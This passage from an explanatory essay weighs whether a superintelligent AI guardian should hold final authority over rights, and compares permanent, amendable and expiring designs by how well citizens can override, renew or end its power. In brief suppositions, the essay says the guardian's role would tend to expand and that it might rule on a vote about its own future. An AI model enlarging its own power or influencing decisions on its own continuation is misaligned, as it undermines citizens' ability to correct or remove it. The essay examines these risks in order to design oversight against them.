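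Rost also considers a superintelligence with a limited role that humans can override and must periodically reauthorise. It would fail four of Rost's six requirements, for reasons that apply to any version of the arrangement. Citizens could not follow its reasoning or effectively contest its power, its role would tend to expand, and too much would depend on a single system. Rost thinks that better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that the first two need new political theory. Meeting the other two requirements, that people can hold the system to account and that they can correct it or shut it down, depends largely on technical progress.

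Some of these safeguards would also fail together. Legislators may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can question its governor and appoint someone else. If they could not evaluate the guardian at all, they would not know what to ask it or when to replace it.

A guardian about as capable as a good judge would avoid most of these problems, because lawyers could follow and criticise its work. But it would then be less clear why anyone should prefer it to a good judge. It might be cheaper, faster and more consistent, but those advantages matter less in deciding who should have the last word on rights.

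### AI in the campaign

The example assumes a fair campaign, which might be hard to achieve. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system drafts a proposal for mass deportations and organises the petition to put it on the ballot. Supporters flood online forums with fake personas and send each voter a personalised message, and 58 percent vote Yes. Altman worries that citizens who see different arguments are no longer taking part in the same debate. Simple AI summaries can also make people think they understand a complicated law when they do not.

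Altman's scenario is an argument about what could happen and does not measure how many votes AI can change. A small effect could easily have decided Ireland's 1995 divorce referendum, which passed by less than one percentage point, but not the guardian's referendum, where one in six Yes voters would have had to switch sides to produce a tie. Altman expects the losing side to doubt a victory that depended on AI persuasion, even when the count is accurate and the margin is large.

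In a referendum on an AI guardian, many voters would ask a chatbot to explain the proposal, and the company that made the chatbot might hope to supply the guardian. Those voters could get their main explanation from an interested party without realising it.

Altman would require labels on AI-generated political material, penalties for campaigns that use AI to fake popular support, and a period for debate before voters decide on a citizens' initiative. He contrasts this debate period with Qatar's November 2024 referendum, in which 90.6 percent of voters approved an end to legislative elections only a few weeks after the emir had announced the vote. More time would have given opponents a better chance to be heard, though it would not have made the vote a free choice between equals.

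The guardian might have to rule on these safeguards in later votes. Suppose the legislature required labels on AI-generated material before a referendum on ending the guardian's power, and a campaign group argued that this violated free speech. The guardian would be deciding the rules of a vote on its own future, so the constitution should give such cases to somebody else.

### Permanent, amendable or temporary

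The answers to the four complainants depend heavily on whether and how the guardian's power can end. There would be no procedure for taking power back from a *permanent* guardian. Under an *amendable* design, a simple majority of voters could reverse a ruling or end the guardian's power at any time, and citizens could force a vote by petition. An *expiring* guardian would lose its power after sixteen years unless a simple majority renewed it, but its rulings would be final until then.

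| | Permanent | Amendable by simple majority | Expires unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No voter** | She lost one fair vote and has no further say. | She can vote to restore the speech law. | She can vote to end the guardian's power, but must wait. |
| **Yes voter who rejects a ruling** | He chose the guardian but cannot change his mind. | He can keep the guardian and vote to reverse the ruling. | He can change his mind about the guardian at the next renewal. |
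| **Person who had no vote** | She never gets a say. | She has a say once she gains the vote. | She has a say at the first renewal after she gains the vote. |
| **Person born later** | He never gets a say. | He has a say once he is old enough to vote. | He has a say at the first renewal after he comes of age. |

The permanent design answers almost none of the complaints. In Hobbes's terms, the people would be a sleeping sovereign who could never wake, at least on questions of rights. An unpopular person, such as the man facing prison for racist speech, would never have to fear a vote to remove his protection. But that protection would depend on the founders' understanding of rights. If Americans had built a permanent guardian in 1788 with the framers' understanding, it might have protected slaveholders' property rights forever.

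The amendable design goes furthest towards meeting the equal-respect objection. If 60 percent of voters supported the speech law, they could restore it, and every vote would count equally. But the guardian's rulings would no longer be final, and the man facing prison could lose his protection at any time. AI could also make petitions so easy to organise that voters faced a referendum on every controversial ruling. Most people might stop voting, leaving the decisions to a committed few. A high signature requirement and a compulsory delay would reduce these risks.

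The main advantage of the expiring design over the Irish system is that it does not depend on politicians' willingness to call a vote. It also avoids the outcome Madison feared, that a country might miss the renewal date and have no government. If the guardian's power lapsed, the legislature would have the final say on rights, as the British Parliament does. The constitution would need to specify whether laws the guardian had voided would come back into force.

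The greater danger is that renewal might become a formality. After sixteen years, legislators might be used to asking the guardian before drafting a law, and few lawyers might have experience deciding rights cases. Revel and Pénigaud argue that people who authorise a leader or an expert normally keep the ability to refuse. If everyone believed an AI system was superintelligent, few people would feel qualified to disagree with it, and authorisation would become "blind deference".

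A voter might renew the guardian's power even if she trusted her own judgment and preferred human judges. Suppose she values a working court 10 points more than the guardian, but counts the burden of building one from nothing as 15 points. She votes to renew. By the next vote, even fewer people have the right experience, the burden has risen to 20 points, and she votes to renew again. Each result looks like approval of the guardian, but she would have chosen the court both times if it had already been in place.

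Ancient Rome appointed dictators in emergencies and limited their terms to six months. Rost recounts that Cincinnatus resolved a crisis in sixteen days in 458 BC and immediately resigned. But Rost argues that such limits worked because others could pressure a dictator to give up power and because his abilities did not greatly exceed theirs. An expiry date in a constitution would not be enough if nobody could take over from the guardian on that date.

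The republic could keep a small human court that independently decided one in ten of the same cases and published its rulings beside the guardian's. This would cost money, but voters could compare the two, and experienced judges would be ready to take over. If switching would then set the voter in the example back only 3 points, that voter would choose the human court. Other voters might still prefer the guardian, and if they won, their vote would be much better evidence of approval. The speech law would still stay void for up to another sixteen years, even if most citizens supported it.
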